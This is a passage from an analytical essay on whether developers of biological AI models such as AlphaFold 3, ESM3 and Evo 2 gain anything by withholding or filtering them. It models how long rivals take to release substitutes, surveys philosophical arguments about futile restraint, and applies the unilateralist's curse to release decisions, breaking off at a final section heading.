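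This makes AlphaFold 3 a rather extreme case. Drug companies are numerous and rich, so a limit that shuts them out creates a large market for a substitute. Fewer start-ups will form when a limit affects only people who study certain viruses, because that group is much smaller and poorer. The six months it took to replace AlphaFold 3 may therefore be closer to the fast end of the range than to the middle.

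### What happened to the non-commercial terms

Three of the rivals copied DeepMind's limit for a while. Baidu released HelixFold3 for non-commercial use, and ByteDance first released Protenix's code on non-commercial terms. Chai Discovery's original terms for Chai-1 also limited the downloadable weights to non-commercial use, according to a review that quotes them on PREreview, a site where scientists comment on unpublished papers. Boltz-1 then came out with no such condition. ByteDance had switched to Apache 2.0 by April 2025, and Chai Discovery now offers its weights under the same licence. A non-commercial condition is hard to keep when a free rival does the same job without it. In *Chai-1 on Modal*, a post on a personal blog, ljmartin attributes Chai Discovery's change to the interest that Boltz-1's licence had attracted. This fits the order of events, but it is one user's impression,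 and the company may have had other reasons.

On 11 November 2024, DeepMind released the code and weights, but only to universities, non-profits, government bodies and other non-commercial users. Around then it also raised the server's quota to twenty predictions a day. The Decoder presents the release as a response to the earlier criticism. Competition may also have contributed, since Baidu and Chai Discovery had already published by then.

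The remaining limits are still in force. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026), which checks whether AlphaFold 3 gives the same answers on different kinds of computer chip, notes that the weights are available only from Google DeepMind. Even the paper's tables and figures carry a notice placing them under DeepMind's terms, because they derive from the model's output. So the limit still inconveniences academics who follow the rules two years on, while a company that wants to predict how a drug binds uses another model. A safety limit could have the same effect, burdening people who were never going to misuse anything.

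### ESM3 and the fate of a company's promise

ESM3 comes closer to a test of restraint for safety's sake. Its developer, EvolutionaryScale, was a start-up founded by scientists who had left Meta in April 2023. At Meta they had built what Amazon's *EvolutionaryScale launches with ESM3* describes as the first large language model for proteins. In June 2024 they launched ESM3 in three sizes, the largest with 98 billion parameters, and sold access to them through an API, which lets customers query a model without holding a copy of it. They published weights only for a small version.

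That small version was also the one EvolutionaryScale filtered. According to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the company removed virus-related data from the training set, along with some proteins from organisms on an official US list of dangerous agents and toxins. It also filtered the vocabulary the model uses to describe what a protein does. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* named transparency and accountability as the principles behind its framework for responsible development.

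Offering the large models through an API served both safety and profit, so that choice alone shows little about how much EvolutionaryScale was willing to give up. The filter on the open model is better evidence, because it took work the company could have skipped and left a gap in the model that nobody would pay more for.

It is hard to say how much was lost by filtering, or when a rival matched ESM3. Chai Discovery reported in September 2024, within three months of ESM3's launch, that Chai-1 had outscored the largest ESM3 at predicting the structures of single proteins, by 0.849 to 0.801 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But ESM3's main attraction was that it could generate new proteins, and comparing models on that takes longer because somebody has to make the proteins in a laboratory and see whether they work.

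EvolutionaryScale seems to have later relaxed one of the model's two limits, the non-commercial condition, while leaving the data filter in place. The model card requires users of the open version to agree to non-commercial use, but by July 2026 the company's website listed the same model under the MIT licence and still described it as safe. The company could hardly have added the missing data to weights that people had already downloaded without training a new model.

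EvolutionaryScale's short run as an independent company ended in November 2025, when its team joined Biohub, the non-profit research organisation founded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan (Gunderson Dettmer, 2025). Alex Rives, the company's chief scientist, became Biohub's head of science. On 27 May 2026, Biohub released a new family of open protein models, which produced designs that bound their targets in laboratory tests (Biohub, 2026).

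The move changed the scientists' incentives, because a start-up that depends on paid queries has a commercial reason to keep its strongest model closed, and a non-profit with a rich founder does not. A company's framework also doesn't automatically bind its scientists' next employer. Their personal commitments do go with them. The team behind the ESM models was among the more than 160 signatories of a public set of commitments on responsible biodesign, and such a pledge still applies to signatories who change jobs. It is more durable than a corporate policy in that respect, but it is also weaker because a chief scientist can be outvoted.

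### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

The Arc Institute, a non-profit in California, set a much narrower limit on its genomic models and released them far more openly. Arc and the chip-maker NVIDIA trained Evo 2 on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA and RNA from more than 128,000 genomes, including those of bacteria, plants and humans. They left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, but kept viruses that infect bacteria. They published nearly everything, including the weights, code and training data, as Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* (2025) announced that February.

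The first Evo had the same exclusion, but it probably mattered less to users. Arc had trained that model only on the genomes of single-celled organisms, so its users were mostly interested in microbes and would hardly have expected it to handle viruses that infect humans or wheat. Evo 2 covered humans and plants, which made the absence of the viruses that infect them noticeable.

Most users can work without noticing the gap. In tests on BRCA1, a gene in which some mutations cause breast cancer, Evo 2 was over 90% accurate at telling harmless mutations from potentially harmful ones, and a geneticist who wants that ability loses nothing if the model is ignorant of viruses. *Nature* still published *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), which appeared online on 4 March 2026. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a post written for the occasion, described how other groups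 were already applying the model. The professional penalty for restraint, which looks severe for a university laboratory in the two-developer example, seems to have been mild here, since Arc withheld only something that a small part of its audience wanted.

The effect of the exclusion is less clear. Arc Institute said that its scientists had made sure the model would not return productive answers to queries about the excluded pathogens. Scale AI, an outside company, compared Evo 2's predictions about the effects of mutations with the actual effects. It found a correlation of about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match, and considered this far too low for reliable misuse. But models trained without such filtering did about as well on the same tests, so Evo 2 may be safe in this respect partly because current models are not very good at the task. Further training can also partly restore abilities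 that a developer has excluded, so Scale AI calls data filtering a useful first step but not a complete defence.

If unfiltered models are also weak, excluding the data prevents little today. It would matter mainly in the future, when a larger model trained on the same kind of data might learn much more from what its developers leave in. In that case, Arc would have been right to establish the habit early, but developers might also learn to rely on a measure that was never tested hard.

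The bacteriophage study shows what genomic models can do with the viruses that Arc kept. The sixteen working phages came from 285 designs, a success rate of about 6%. *From prompts to genomes* describes such phages as viable and substantially new in evolutionary terms, but warns that a fluent sequence is not necessarily a feasible genome, which must replicate, fit into its particle and suit its host. It also points out that the less a design resembles anything known, the harder it is to predict from its relatives what it will do, so judging its safety requires more testing.

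The phage result is a sign that Arc's choice of which viruses to exclude was sensible, because phages infect only bacteria and doctors hope to use them against infections that antibiotics no longer cure. Excluding all viruses would have ruled out that work. But the result also means that such models can now sometimes write a complete viral genome, which makes the choice of training data a more serious decision than it was when nobody knew whether the approach would work.

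### Vetted access at the large companies

In 2026 the largest companies have turned to vetting users instead. In April OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a life-science research model for vetted users. In July Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs published a statement on bioresilience, a society's ability to prevent and withstand biological threats, which also relies on vetted access. Vetting avoids the weakness of data exclusion, since outsiders can't further train a model they don't have. It also lets the company keep abilities that a filter would destroy and offer them to vaccine researchers who pass the check.

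Restricting access is easier for these companies than it would be for most developers, because they already have to identify the organisations they bill. Pharmaceutical firms can easily prove what they are, but small university groups are more likely to struggle, especially in countries where the company has no office and knows no one who could vouch for them. As with ESM3's larger versions, the limit also suits the business, although it may still be good protection. Security and commercial interest overlap particularly closely for Isomorphic Labs, which benefited in 2024 from restrictions that DeepMind defended on commercial grounds. Outsiders cannot easily tell how far the newer, security-minded arrangements would survive if they started to lose the company money.

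Neither case is old enough to show how rivals respond. Going by AlphaFold 3's history, substitutes for GPT-Rosalind might be appearing about now, six months after its launch. But the response may be slower if matching it takes a frontier language model, because only a handful of companies can afford to try, whereas a university clinic built Boltz-1 with some help. Nearly all of those companies already have safeguards on their language models, so the first comparable model may well come with limits of its own. Those limits could come from one company copying another, or just as easily from companies with similar lawyers and fears reaching the same conclusion separately.

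### Did later genome models adopt Evo's exclusion?

Judging by the available counts, the exclusion has not become a norm. Almost all the models in Epoch AI's database date from September 2024 or later, so most came out after both the first Evo and ESM3. Apart from the frontier language models, only about six documented any filtering of training data. Evo 2 is presumably one of them, and even if the others were all genome models that had followed Arc's example, the group would be very small.

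However, the figure is a poor measure of how many developers rejected the idea. Much of the database has nothing to do with genomes, and many genome models are trained on a single species or a few related ones. A group that trains only on human or crop DNA has no viral genomes to exclude, so it cannot follow Arc's example. The count also leaves out exclusions that nobody reported. Finally, the database came out only a year after Evo 2, and a single project in this field can easily take that long, so other developers had little time to adopt the practice.

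The exclusion can also spread without anyone deciding to adopt it. Arc's chief technology officer, Dave Burke, compared Evo 2 to an operating system kernel, the core on which other people build applications. Developers who adapt Evo 2 to a narrower task start from a model that was not trained on the excluded viruses, and unless they add such data themselves, their version has the same gap. The same is true for anyone who trains a new model on Arc's published dataset. Since about one in five biological models is adapted from an earlier one, this inheritance could matter more than persuasion. A survey of papers would miss nearly all of it, because few papers list an inherited exclusion as a safeguard.

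Settling the matter would require knowing the share of exclusions among genome models broad enough for their developers to have faced the choice. That share could be much higher than the overall counts suggest, but there is no evidence in the counts that most of these developers have followed Arc.

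## Does one developer's restraint achieve anything if a rival releases a comparable model?

About six months after DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3, any company could download a model that was roughly as good. One could conclude from such cases that holding a model back is futile. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of reasoning in a 1975 essay, which later appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). In his example, a scientist takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country didn't develop them, but he says, correctly, that somebody else will take the job if he refuses it.

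For a developer of a biological model, this replacement argument goes as follows:

1. If we withhold our model, another developer will release a comparable one.
2. Anyone who wants to misuse our model can use the other one, so withholding ours prevents no harm.
3. Withholding has no other good effects.
4. Withholding has costs, both for us and for science.
5. Nobody has a reason to do something that has costs and achieves nothing.

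The conclusion, "we should release our model," follows if all five premises are true, but the argument leaves out when the other developer will release its model.

### How long a substitute takes

Suppose N rivals are able and willing to release a comparable model without limits, and each does so independently and at random at a rate of r a year. The chance that a given rival has released nothing after t years is e^(−rt), and the chance that none of them has is e^(−Nrt). The average wait for the first release is 1/(Nr) years. If r is 0.2, a single rival would take five years on average, and the first release from a group of five would take one year on average.

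| Rivals (r = 0.2) | Average delay | Chance of no substitute after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years | 82% |
| 5 | 1 year | 37% |
| 20 | 3 months | 2% |

In every row of the table, someone is certain to release a substitute eventually. So "someone else will do it" can be true even when one developer's decision delays access to a dangerous model by years.

Publishing the method makes the rivals faster. If a detailed paper raises r from 0.2 to 0.8, the average delay with five rivals falls from a year to three months, the same as if fifteen more rivals had joined. The paper may also raise N by bringing in groups that could not have developed the method themselves. A developer that publishes everything except the weights may therefore make most of the sacrifice that restraint requires and still lose most of the delay. The six months it took to replace AlphaFold 3, whose method was public,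 would be typical if N times r were about 2, but a single case is weak evidence for any particular value.

Rivals' release dates are linked in practice. If twenty rivals are all waiting for the same public dataset, they might finish in the same month, and the delay one developer gains by holding back would depend more on when the dataset appears than on the number of rivals. The delay also depends on how far along the rivals are, because every project takes some minimum time. A rival that hasn't started can't release a model next week, but one that was about to publish may do so tomorrow.

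Uncertainty about r increases the expected delay. Suppose a developer with five rivals thinks r is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. The delay would average two years in the first case and eight months in the second, so the developer should expect about sixteen months, compared with twelve if it used the average rate of 0.2. A developer that isn't sure how soon a rival will release a comparable model therefore has somewhat more reason to hold back than its best guess of r suggests.

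### What a delay is worth

Delay is most useful when defences are improving. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, but GovAI expects this screening will have to improve along with design tools, because a designed agent might not resemble any known pathogen. The Frontier Model Forum reports that upgraded screening software has caught some sequences of concern that AI had reworked, though the software's developers will have to keep adapting it.

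As a made-up example, suppose a released model carries a 1% annual risk of a disaster at first, and better defences halve this risk every two years. If the developer releases the model today, the chance of a disaster ever happening is about 2.8%. Withholding the model reduces that chance to about 2.6% with twenty rivals, 2.1% with five and 1.0% with one.

If the annual risk stayed at 1% forever, a disaster would eventually be certain, and the delay would only postpone it. The risk could also rise, because cheaper laboratory work helps attackers too. According to GovAI, the price of gene synthesis fell by a factor of 1,000 between 2000 and 2016. If the risk did rise, the delay would prevent exposure only in the early years, when the risk was lowest.

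Time alone doesn't improve defences, and defenders can do little to prepare for a model that nobody outside the company has seen. The developer could let screening companies test their software against the model before anyone else gets it. The Frontier Model Forum similarly suggests that developers consider offering trusted access for defensive work before opening their tools more widely.

### What else restraint changes

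The rival's model may also be worse, and the difference can matter even if benchmark scores are close. Biologists have to make and test many designs to find one that works. If the rival's designs work half as often, someone misusing the model has to test about twice as many, which takes more money and skill and gives others more chances to notice. A model that is harder to run also hinders people with weak computing skills, although AI agents are reducing this obstacle.

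Withholding a model also prevents others from building on it until a substitute appears. A widely used base model can have dozens of fine-tuned versions. Some of these may be better at a dangerous task than the original, and the base model's developers cannot decide what limits they have.

Publishing a model trained without certain data, as Arc did with Evo 2, shows that a model can be useful without that data, which releasing nothing would not show. This evidence can influence funders or officials who are considering requiring such exclusions but have heard that they would ruin the science.

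Restraint can also influence other developers. In the delay model, persuading one of five rivals to hold back extends the average delay from twelve months to fifteen. Persuading one of two extends it from two and a half years to five, and persuading a sole rival prevents the release altogether. Even a small chance of influence is therefore worth more when there are few rivals, unless the developers are in a game of chicken, where one developer's caution makes the other more likely to release.

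Glover thought that effects of this kind were the most promising answer to his weapons scientist. Taking the job would make such work a little more respectable among colleagues who value the scientist's opinion, and refusing on principle would make it a little less so. Refusing would also free him to do something more useful, which the other applicants may not have intended to do. A laboratory that drops a dangerous model could similarly move its staff to screening. But Glover admitted that these effects don't always settle the matter, since a scientist with no reputation, a large family and no other job offer might have little influence and a great deal to lose.

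### What restraint costs

A developer that withholds a model also prevents its medical use. Aharony (2026), in *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, mentions a protein language model that helped researchers make antibodies bind up to 37 times more strongly to coronavirus variants that had escaped earlier antibodies. Delaying such a tool during a pandemic could lead to more deaths.

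Managed access avoids some of this loss. But in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, Rivera (2025) considers it too expensive for academic groups and concludes that it is probably not the right approach for current tools, although the next generation may require stricter controls.

However, the replacement argument weakens the case for release as well as the case for restraint. If misusers will soon be able to use a rival's model to the same effect, so will vaccine researchers. Withholding a model therefore prevents harm and delays benefits only until the substitute arrives, so having more rivals makes the decision less important but doesn't change which choice is better. The developer that withholds its model still gives up grants and recognition, however soon a rival replaces it.

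The laboratory in the first section would lose $100,000 by holding back. If its model would do the world $1 million more harm than good each year and r is 0.2, withholding it is worth $5 million to the world with one rival, $1 million with five and $250,000 with twenty. The benefit falls to $100,000, the amount the laboratory loses, only with fifty rivals. That loss overstates the cost to the world, because some of the citations and grants the laboratory gives up will go to a rival.

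Restraint can make things worse if users move to a less careful supplier. The owner of an API can monitor what people ask the model to do, as Rivera notes, but nobody can monitor a model that people run on their own computers. If the rival's model becomes the one everybody fine-tunes, its lack of limits will carry over to later models, just as Evo 2's exclusion does.

The restrained developer may also lose influence. People in the field tend to listen to those whose tools they use, and a group with no current model may not be invited when others write standards. But Glover argued that refusing has an advantage, because a scientist who takes a weapons job and then campaigns against such work looks like a hypocrite. Refusing probably earns a developer more credibility with officials and the public than with other developers, who may think it has dropped out of the field.

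### When a substitute is certain

Philosophers disagree about whether it could still be wrong for a developer to release a model when a comparable one is already public and the developer has no influence over anyone.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that the benefit of an act is the difference it makes rather than a share of what a group achieves. In one of his examples, floodwater has trapped a hundred miners, and four people are ready to stand on a platform, which is enough to raise the lift and save them. A fifth rescuer who joined them could claim a share of the hundred lives, but ought instead to save ten people elsewhere whom nobody else will save. By this standard, a developer whose restraint would prevent nothing should spend its effort on something that helps. *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020) similarly concludes that when everyone else is certain to cause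 the harm anyway, it is sensible not to bother with a futile gesture, and the fault lies with the others.

But Parfit didn't think this excused everyone involved. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either shot would have killed him, neither makes a difference given what the other does. In *Reasons and Persons* he held that both act wrongly, because together they kill him. Two developers who release equally dangerous models are in much the same position, and neither is excused by the other's release. A developer that held back would not share the blame, because Parfit blamed only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

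Four years later, in the unpublished draft *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) called his earlier appeal to groups a mistake and tried to judge each person's act on its own instead. If a person loses nothing by holding back and there is the slightest chance that enough others will hold back too, that person should do so. If there is no chance, whether people deserve blame depends on their motives. Restraint usually does involve some loss, which by Parfit's account makes this a coordination problem with the same structure as the assurance game, so the answer depends on how likely the others are to join. The book chapter *Overdetermination and Obligation* also rejects the appeal to groups, but on its account whether the act itself is wrong, and not just whether the person deserves blame, depends on what the person intends.

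Many people would refuse to release the model even if refusing achieved nothing. Glover calls this attitude the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said that the lie might come into the world but not through him. Glover objects that other people may suffer so that one person can avoid taking part in a wrong. The objection seems weak here because, if an equivalent model is already available, other people lose almost nothing when a developer keeps its own private, and nearly all of the loss falls on the developer.

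The excuse fails more clearly when each release adds a little harm. In another of Glover's examples, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl and claims to have harmed nobody, since no villager would notice the loss of one bean, but together the bandits leave the villagers with nothing to eat. Glover concludes that each bandit did a hundredth of the total harm. This reasoning applies to the risk of accidents, which each release increases, but not to the risk of misuse when a misuser can already download an equivalent model.

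### When a substitute is only likely

Developers seldom know that a rival will immediately release a comparable model. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) reasons about such cases using the example of buying a chicken. The butcher orders chickens in crates of 25, so 24 out of 25 purchases have no effect and one triggers an order for 25 more. A customer who doesn't know where the count stands has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens to suffer, so the expected harm of each purchase is the suffering of one chicken.

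A developer that is 90% sure a rival will immediately release a comparable model still has a 10% chance of making the whole difference by withholding its own. Suppose releasing the model would cause a thousand deaths if no rival released one. Withholding it would then save a hundred lives in expectation. Parfit warned against ignoring small chances when the stakes are very high. A nuclear engineer may disregard a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person but not the same chance of killing a million.

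Kagan's chance of 1 in 25 depends on the customer's ignorance. Budolfson (2018) rejects this kind of answer in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) describes one of his reasons, which is that someone who knows how much slack there is in a supply chain may have good grounds to think their own purchase is much less likely to matter than the average one. Developers often have information of this kind. If five comparable models are already online, a developer almost certainly knows that its own would not be the first.

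The philosopher Julia Nefsky replied to Kagan that in some cases one person's act has no chance of making a difference (summarised in Nefsky 2016, *Featured Philosop-her*). Kagan accepted that his calculation does not cover cases where each act has only an imperceptible effect, and he thought these needed a more complicated argument.

This dispute matters less for developers than for shoppers, because the first unrestricted release of a dangerous model is a fairly clear trigger. Before that release, a developer can apply Kagan's method, using its own estimate instead of the average. Afterwards, it has to justify restraint by the influence of its example, or by the arguments about groups and clean hands.

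### Do these models matter to an attacker?

The case for restraint also assumes that a biological model would help somebody carry out an attack, which many developers of such models doubt. Rivera reports that several protein designers at a January 2025 workshop argued that a design is not a hazard until somebody makes it, and that finding one that works takes extensive laboratory testing. Aharony, who wants more research on the safety of these models, concedes that they may add little to the risk of a catastrophe if laboratory skill and equipment remain the main barriers. Some of that skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and seldom write down. If the doubters are right, the risk in the made-up example might be a hundredth of the figure assumed, and withholding the model would achieve little even if no rival existed.

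One reply is that some people already have the skill. GovAI says that thousands of people can make viruses from scratch without AI. Since they can already do the laboratory work, a tool that produced more dangerous designs would add to what they could do. Presumably very few of them want to start a pandemic, so a sceptic can accept the number and still consider the risk low. Rivera answers the protein designers that better models will produce designs that need less testing, and that it is better to catch a threat at the design stage than after somebody has built it.

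Aharony raises a separate doubt about data exclusion. All organisms are related, so a model trained without certain genomes may still learn some of the same things from the rest. Leaving out certain viruses achieves little if the model gains most of the dangerous ability this way, but otherwise it could reduce the risk while leaving most research unaffected. Researchers could test this, but they seem to have published few measurements.

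General-purpose AI may also make restraint by biological tool developers irrelevant. The Frontier Model Forum warns that frontier systems may increasingly approximate restricted tools using published papers, public data and open software, or help users restore abilities that a developer left out. In the delay model, this would raise both r and N, because existing rivals would work faster and less expert groups could join them. If a general-purpose model could do the biological work on its own, someone planning misuse might not need a specialised tool.

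It isn't clear that general-purpose AI will replace specialised biological tools. Aharony points out that biological data differ a great deal from text and that nobody knows whether general-purpose AI will learn to reason directly about genomes. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that companies building frontier systems test whether their models can recreate restricted tools, and a company that found such an ability could limit it. If general-purpose AI did replace the specialised tools, there would at first be far fewer developers whose restraint mattered. Under the delay model, each company's decision to hold back would then have a larger effect, at least until someone published the weights of a comparable system.

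## When developers disagree about the danger, does the most optimistic one decide?

Unlike the two developers in the payoff tables, real developers disagree about how much harm a release would do. If each can publish a comparable model without asking the others, the one with the most optimistic estimate decides for everyone, and that estimate is usually too optimistic. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this tendency the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

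### How likely is a mistaken release?

Suppose N developers hold comparable models and all want only what is best for the world. Publishing the weights has a true value V, equal to its benefits minus its harms. Nobody knows V, so each developer forms an estimate V + d, where d is a random error that is equally likely to be positive or negative and is independent of the other developers' errors. A developer publishes if its estimate is above zero.

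1. A developer holds back if V + d is zero or less, which means that d is −V or less. If F(x) is the probability that an error is x or less, the chance that one developer holds back is F(−V).
2. Because the errors are independent, the chance that all N developers hold back is F(−V)^N.
3. At least one of them therefore publishes with probability 1 − F(−V)^N.

Bostrom and colleagues assume that the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so the unit of value is roughly the size of a typical error. If V is −1, F(1) is 0.841, so a single developer publishes by mistake 16% of the time. The chance that at least one developer does so rises quickly as the number of developers grows.

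| True value of release | 1 developer | 4 developers | 5 developers | 20 developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 31% | 77% | 84% | 99.9% |
| −1 | 16% | 50% | 58% | 97% |
| −2 | 2% | 9% | 11% | 37% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 3% |

The curse is weak when a release is so harmful that nearly everyone can see the danger. But harm in the table is relative to disagreement, so even a potential catastrophe belongs in the top row if developers' estimates of it vary widely enough. Estimates for biological models probably vary widely, since researchers disagree about whether current tools add much risk at all.

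The group rarely makes the opposite mistake. If V is +1, all five developers wrongly hold back only about 1 time in 10,000. Adding developers makes their average estimate more accurate, but it also moves the highest estimate further from the truth. On average, the highest of five estimates is 1.2 standard deviations too high, and the highest of twenty is 1.9 too high.

### Why good intentions don't help

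In this theoretical model, no developer acts out of greed. The remedies for a prisoner's dilemma, such as a fine or a conditional grant, change what a developer gains by releasing, but a laboratory that sincerely expects its AI model to save lives isn't releasing it for private gain. Assuring the laboratory that its rivals will hold back, which is what developers need in an assurance game, wouldn't help either, because an optimistic laboratory may conclude that the world is missing a benefit that only it can provide.

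The most optimistic developer does not know what the others think or why. Knowing this would not help players in a prisoner's dilemma, who already agree about the payoffs. A fine would still reduce mistaken releases under the unilateralist's curse, because developers would need a higher estimate of a release's value before publishing. But the right fine would depend on the number of developers and the typical size of their errors, which a regulator is unlikely to know.

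### A case from virology

In *Horsepox synthesis*, Lewis (2018) asked whether the unilateralist's curse had already led to a mistake in biotechnology. Researchers had made horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox that no longer circulates and does not cause disease in humans. Critics worried that publishing the work would help someone recreate smallpox. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018), two leading journals rejected the paper before *PLOS One* published it in January 2018. The rejections may have had nothing to do with security, but authors need only one willing journal, so the most permissive editor decides whether a paper is published.

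Well-informed people disagreed about the danger. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, concluded that such experiments would remain technically difficult even after publication, which limits misuse by some kinds of people. If they are right, publication may have been worthwhile, and the case is not an example of the unilateralist's curse. An outsider can't tell whether an optimist is mistaken just from the fact that they acted alone.

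### Comparing notes

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, by which people in this position become less likely to act alone, just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. One way is to share data and reasoning. A laboratory about to publish weights would show its test results to other groups able to build such a model and ask for theirs. If five developers averaged their independent estimates, the chance of a mistaken release at V = −1 would fall from 58% to about 1%.

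A single fact can sometimes change a decision. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a natural sample of the horsepox virus, and Lederman, who sponsored the work to synthesise it, told NPR that he would not have been interested in doing so had he known that a natural sample was available (KPBS, 2018).

However, a laboratory can't consult groups it doesn't know about, and the consultation may itself spread dangerous information. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) use "information hazard" to mean the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Test results that show what a model does unusually well could be such a hazard. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish point out that telling one key researcher about a risky idea can sometimes provide almost all the benefit of sharing it while avoiding most of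 the risk. A laboratory could similarly show its results to one or two trusted reviewers, though it would then have fewer estimates to average.

Lewis and colleagues give advice that affects when developers should consult each other, though they do not mention the curse by name. They recommend judging the hazard before the work begins, where possible, because a late attempt at secrecy can draw attention to the information it is meant to hide. For a model, that means talking before training, when the developer can still change the data and no doctoral student's thesis depends on publication. They also advise asking how much the information would help good and bad actors, and disclosing it in the way that puts bad actors at the greatest disadvantage. How much it would help bad actors depends on who they are. A few sophisticated groups would probably rediscover an easy finding anyway, but publishing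 it could remove an obstacle for many unsophisticated ones.

Even full discussion may not produce agreement. In a controversy that began in 2011, a US advisory board recommended against publishing two papers on bird flu. Scientists, governments and the World Health Organization held many meetings about this kind of research. Years later, Lewis and colleagues considered the arguments about publication largely unresolved.

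### Discounting one's own estimate

A laboratory can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. The method comes from auctions, where the winner has often overestimated the item's value and so pays too much. A careful bidder therefore offers what they would think the item was worth if they learned that everyone else had valued it less. Likewise, a laboratory can ask whether it would still want to publish if every other group able to do so had considered it and decided not to.

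Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold for a case where good and bad releases are equally likely beforehand and V varies about as much as the errors in developers' estimates. A lone developer should publish if its estimate is above zero, but each of two developers should require an estimate above 0.54, and each of four an estimate above 1. With four developers, raising the threshold from zero to 1 cuts the chance of a mistaken release at V = −1 from 50% to 9%, while a release worth +1 still happens 94% of the time.

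A laboratory can treat its rivals' silence as evidence of danger if they have finished comparable models and kept them private, but not if they are still training them. Even if they are still training, it makes sense for the laboratory to discount its own optimism somewhat, because publishing changes the long-run outcome only if the groups that finish later would have held back.

The post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people often overlook how much the unilateralist's curse depends on naive decision-makers. If a laboratory thinks publication is good, its choice still matters only if everyone else holds back. If the others publish whenever they judge publication good, their holding back means they all judged it bad, so the laboratory should hold back too. But if every laboratory reasons this way and holds back whatever its own view, their restraint is no evidence of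 their views, and each laboratory can trust its own judgment again. Laboratories can avoid this circularity if each one with a favourable view publishes only some of the time.

In the post's example, fifteen people each have a 75% chance of judging correctly whether publication is good. To act rationally, each person who favours publication should publish with a probability of about 15%. If publication is in fact harmful, the chance that at least one of them publishes is then about 43%, compared with 99% if everyone who favours publication goes ahead. A majority vote would reduce the chance to 2%.

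People also tend to discount too little. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) analyses bidding experiments by Holt and Sherman in which people bid 3.78 on average when the rational bid was about 3. In the mirror-image design, they bid only 0.74 when the rational bid was about 1. The post on rational unilateralists cites evidence that companies bidding in US federal auctions do much better. One likely reason is that they bid repeatedly and find out when they have overpaid, whereas a laboratory may never learn that somebody misused its model.

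### Letting the group decide

Under the remaining remedy, a laboratory can keep its own opinion but must let the group decide what to do. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought." They show that even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would work because only one estimate could then trigger a release. A vote is better because it uses everyone's judgment.

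| How five developers decide | Harmful release goes ahead (V = −1) | Good release is blocked (V = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Each on its own estimate | 58% | 0.01% |
| One, chosen in advance, decides for all | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| Average of all five estimates | 1% | 1% |

Biologists have deferred to a group's judgment before. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where scientists agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought could aid weapons development, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that could be misused. Bostrom and colleagues think the screening may have helped even though it had no legal force.

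A laboratory about to publish weights would have to agree to a panel's ruling or a vote before knowing the result, and follow it even if still convinced that the model would save lives. If no vote is possible, Bostrom and colleagues suggest predicting how a majority of the groups able to publish would vote and acting on that prediction. A prediction is less reliable than a vote because people tend to overestimate how many others share their views.

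It is also unclear who should vote. A vote limited to groups able to publish would favour the optimists, because a group that considers a model too dangerous may never build it. Arc, for example, would have no say in whether to release a genome model trained on the viruses it excluded from its own training data. The people a pandemic would kill would have no say either. A developer that intends to publish whatever the result should arguably be excluded, since it would influence the others' choices without being bound by the vote.

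A laboratory that holds back on its own achieves much less than one would expect from the table. With five developers, it reduces the chance of a mistaken release only from 58% to 50%.

### When one cautious party can block something good

The curse also works in reverse. If something good requires everyone's consent, the most pessimistic party decides, and the formula is the same with the sign changed. Suppose any one of five reviewers can refuse a vaccine researcher access to a restricted model. If granting access is worth +1, the chance that at least one reviewer wrongly refuses is 58%.

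One cautious party can block the others when several institutions each hold an essential part of a dataset, or when a model's co-owners must all agree to its release. This isn't true of ordinary decisions about publishing weights, because a cautious developer can't stop another from releasing a comparable model. Nor is it true of Arc's data exclusion, since other developers can still train on viral genomes from public archives. A reviewer who can block a release should ask whether refusing would still seem right if everyone else had approved. Replacing unanimous consent with a majority vote also makes it less likely that one overly cautious party will decide the outcome.

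A single owner can also cause harm by being too cautious. In 2013, researchers reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because no treatment existed. Lewis and colleagues argue that withholding the sequence severely restricted the number of groups able to develop a treatment. When other laboratories obtained samples, their findings contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins. The secrecy had made it harder to discover that the danger was smaller than it seemed.

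### How well the model fits biological AI

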